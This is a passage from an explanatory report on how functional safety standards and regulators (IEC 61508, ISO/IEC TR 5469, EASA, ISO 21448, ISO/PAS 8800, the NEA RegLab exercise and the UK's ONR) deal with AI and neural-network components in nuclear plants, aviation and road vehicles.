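The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency used a hypothetical safety case to explore what regulators might accept. The exercise, called RegLab, concerned an AI system that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data, so the AI was itself the monitor. About 30 regulators, operators, vendors and other specialists met in Toronto in October 2025 to discuss it, according to the agency's *AI in nuclear operations*.

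According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, project participants concluded that explaining the AI's output is not enough where failure has serious safety consequences. The document also lists the need for independent layers of protection and for well-governed data that represent the plant's conditions. It recommends working groups to develop good practice for verifying AI and setting limits on its use.

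Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants discussed, as one option, checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. A water balance like the one missing at Texas City would be such a check. Independent barriers matter most if operators use the AI to justify running closer to the plant's limits, because a missed anomaly then leaves less room for recovery. The exercise tested arguments rather than a working monitor, so it produced no detection rates.

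ONR examined more concrete proposals with companies that wanted to inspect welds and handle radioactive waste. The weld system looks for defects in radiographs. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) gives its target as a 90% probability of detecting defects that need action, with 95% confidence. By the formula for failure-free trials, finding 29 out of 29 such defects would meet this target. The target is far easier to meet than those for safety-critical control, and the weld system would be only one of several layers of protection.

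In one of the waste proposals, a network picks out particular items from images, and a separate gamma detector, which uses no AI, checks their radioactivity. The network's detection performance was about 80%, while the existing manual process had sent no items to the wrong place. The proposal therefore depends on the rest of the process catching the network's mistakes.

ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would conflict with UK rules, though this is not a formal regulatory position. After installation, companies would have to monitor the data for changes and decide which ones require revalidating the system. They could start with strict controls and relax some as they gained experience. A company that buys its AI from a supplier remains legally accountable for it.

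### What IEC 61508 requires of diagnostics

Many of the rules that these proposals would have to satisfy come from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, or from standards based on it. For hardware, the standard links the permitted use of a part to how well its tests detect dangerous failures. Under one of its two methods, engineers calculate the *safe failure fraction*:

(safe failures + dangerous failures that the tests detect) / all failures

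Suppose a processor has an expected 1,000 failures per billion hours. Of these, 400 are safe and 600 are dangerous, and the tests detect 540 of the dangerous ones. The fraction is (400 + 540) / 1,000, or 94%. For complex parts such as processors, this fraction and the amount of redundancy determine the highest of the four safety levels that engineers can claim:

| Safe failure fraction | No redundancy | Able to tolerate one fault |
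|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | Level 1 |
| 60% to below 90% | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| 90% to below 99% | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| 99% or more | Level 3 | Level 4 |

The tests must also run often enough. If a controller acts continuously and has no redundancy, the interval between tests plus the time needed to reach a safe state must be shorter than the time from the failure to the accident. When a fault shuts off the tank's inflow, the pump starts to suck air after two minutes. If restoring the flow takes 30 seconds, the tests must run less than 90 seconds apart, so a daily self-test would not qualify, however many faults it detected.

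A gap in a network's training has no failure rate to enter in this calculation, so it falls under the standard's software rules, which require a controlled development process.

### Why the software methods do not carry over

That process includes structural testing and requirements tracing. In structural testing, developers run tests until they have exercised every line of code and, for the higher safety levels, every outcome of each decision. Ladkin argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse.

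The tank network shows how little structural testing may prove. Its program multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero, using the same few lines for each hidden unit. When the shortfall is 0.2 metres and the level is falling by 0.1 metres a minute, the first unit's sum is positive and the second's is negative. This single test therefore exercises every line and both outcomes of the check for negative sums. It does not reveal that the network will add water to an overfull tank, because that behaviour comes from the weights.

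Requirement tracing links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. In the tank network, no single weight implements the requirement not to add water when the tank is too full. Setting the second unit's outgoing weight to zero would stop the bad command. But it would also lower the network's command when the drain valve jams open, from 3.55 to 1.95 cubic metres a minute, which is less than half of what the tank needs.

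Adelard describes the same problem in larger networks. Retraining to correct one error can change the outputs for all inputs and introduce new errors, so developers have to retest the whole network. With conventional software, they can often retest only the parts that a change affects. Adelard considers it debatable whether an AI component can contain a "fault" in the usual sense, because its behaviour comes from data rather than an engineered design.

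### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on these gaps, known as TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) acknowledges that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The report groups AI technologies by how far existing standards can apply to them, and sets out three main types of protective architecture:

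- **Supervision with constraints.** A separate function keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, as a barrier function does when it filters a command.
- **Detection and switching.** A monitor detects a problem and the system switches away from the AI component, as in the Simplex architecture.
- **Redundancy and diversity.** Several networks or different methods perform the same task, and the system compares their results.

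Supervision, switching and redundancy require different evidence. For supervision, engineers have to show that the limits are safe and that the supervisor can enforce them in time. For switching, they also have to show that the monitor detects enough problems and that the fallback works. For redundancy, they have to show that the channels rarely fail together. Engineers can develop a supervisor under the existing standards if it contains no AI, but if the monitor is a neural network, they have to solve the same problem for the monitor as for the original network.

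Ladkin objects that the report's general description of an AI system does not fit adaptive controllers such as the one on NASA's F-15. The report describes a model that holds the knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it to produce, for example, a prediction. An adaptive controller instead sends commands to the control surfaces and gets its information from the aircraft's response. Ladkin concludes that the report's reasoning does not automatically apply to such controllers. His objection is limited, because the report gives prediction only as an example of an output, but it does mean that engineers cannot assume the report covers every learned controller.

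TR 5469 gives advice but sets no requirements, so a company cannot prove a product is safe by claiming to follow it. Ladkin notes that courts may still treat such documents as a guide to good professional practice.

The successor, technical specification TS 22440, will contain requirements. ISO/IEC registered its first part as a project in May 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project description from the German standards body DIN, that part covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect systems using AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Engineers are to use it alongside existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, on 11 April 2026. Committee drafts can still change, so they are not a stable basis for approving a product.

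### Aviation

Aviation authorities approve a design before it enters service, and the company seeking approval must supply the evidence. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not networks that keep learning in service, like the one on the F-15.

Because developers cannot trace requirements into individual weights, EASA asks for "learning assurance". Under this approach, developers set requirements for the training data, show that the data represent the operational design domain, and verify both the trained network and the version installed in the aircraft. During operation, the system should also check that its inputs and outputs stay within the limits for which the applicant has demonstrated its performance, and alert the user if they do not.

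The applicant has to show that this monitoring works, which the runway tests by Dario and colleagues suggest will be difficult for camera images.

In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, moving from guidance towards regulation, and took comments until February 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards organisations, have worked together since 2019 on a development process for aviation products that use machine learning. Their joint standard, ARP6983 in SAE's numbering and ED-324 in EUROCAE's, was still a draft in 2025.

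### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the automotive counterpart of IEC 61508, deals with malfunctions. A separate automotive standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that occur when nothing is broken, either because a function is not good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows why both are needed. An experimental Uber vehicle hit a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. According to Ladkin, the sensors had detected her, but the system kept reclassifying her during the last five seconds. The sensors could have passed a diagnostic test throughout. Ladkin adds that Uber had replaced the braking system installed by Volvo, the manufacturer, with its own, which braked less than a second before the impact.

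Under ISO 21448, developers look for situations that could trigger such behaviour. They classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. They then try to make the known hazards safe and to find the unknown ones through analysis and testing. A fallen tree in snow might be an unknown hazard until a test vehicle fails to recognise one. Developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, then monitor both individual vehicles and the whole fleet for new hazards once the vehicles are on the road.

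ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts this approach to AI and includes a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems (ISO, 2024). Developers have to build a safety argument that covers the training data, the network and its use in the vehicle, and keep checking that the argument holds after release. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

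The carmaker and its suppliers must produce this evidence, but who checks it depends on the country. In Europe an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Some driver-assistance systems rely on the driver to monitor them. Ladkin cites at least two fatal Tesla crashes in which the Autopilot system did not recognise an obstacle and the driver did not react. Because inattention is foreseeable, ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to consider what happens when drivers do not watch the road, even if they have been instructed to.
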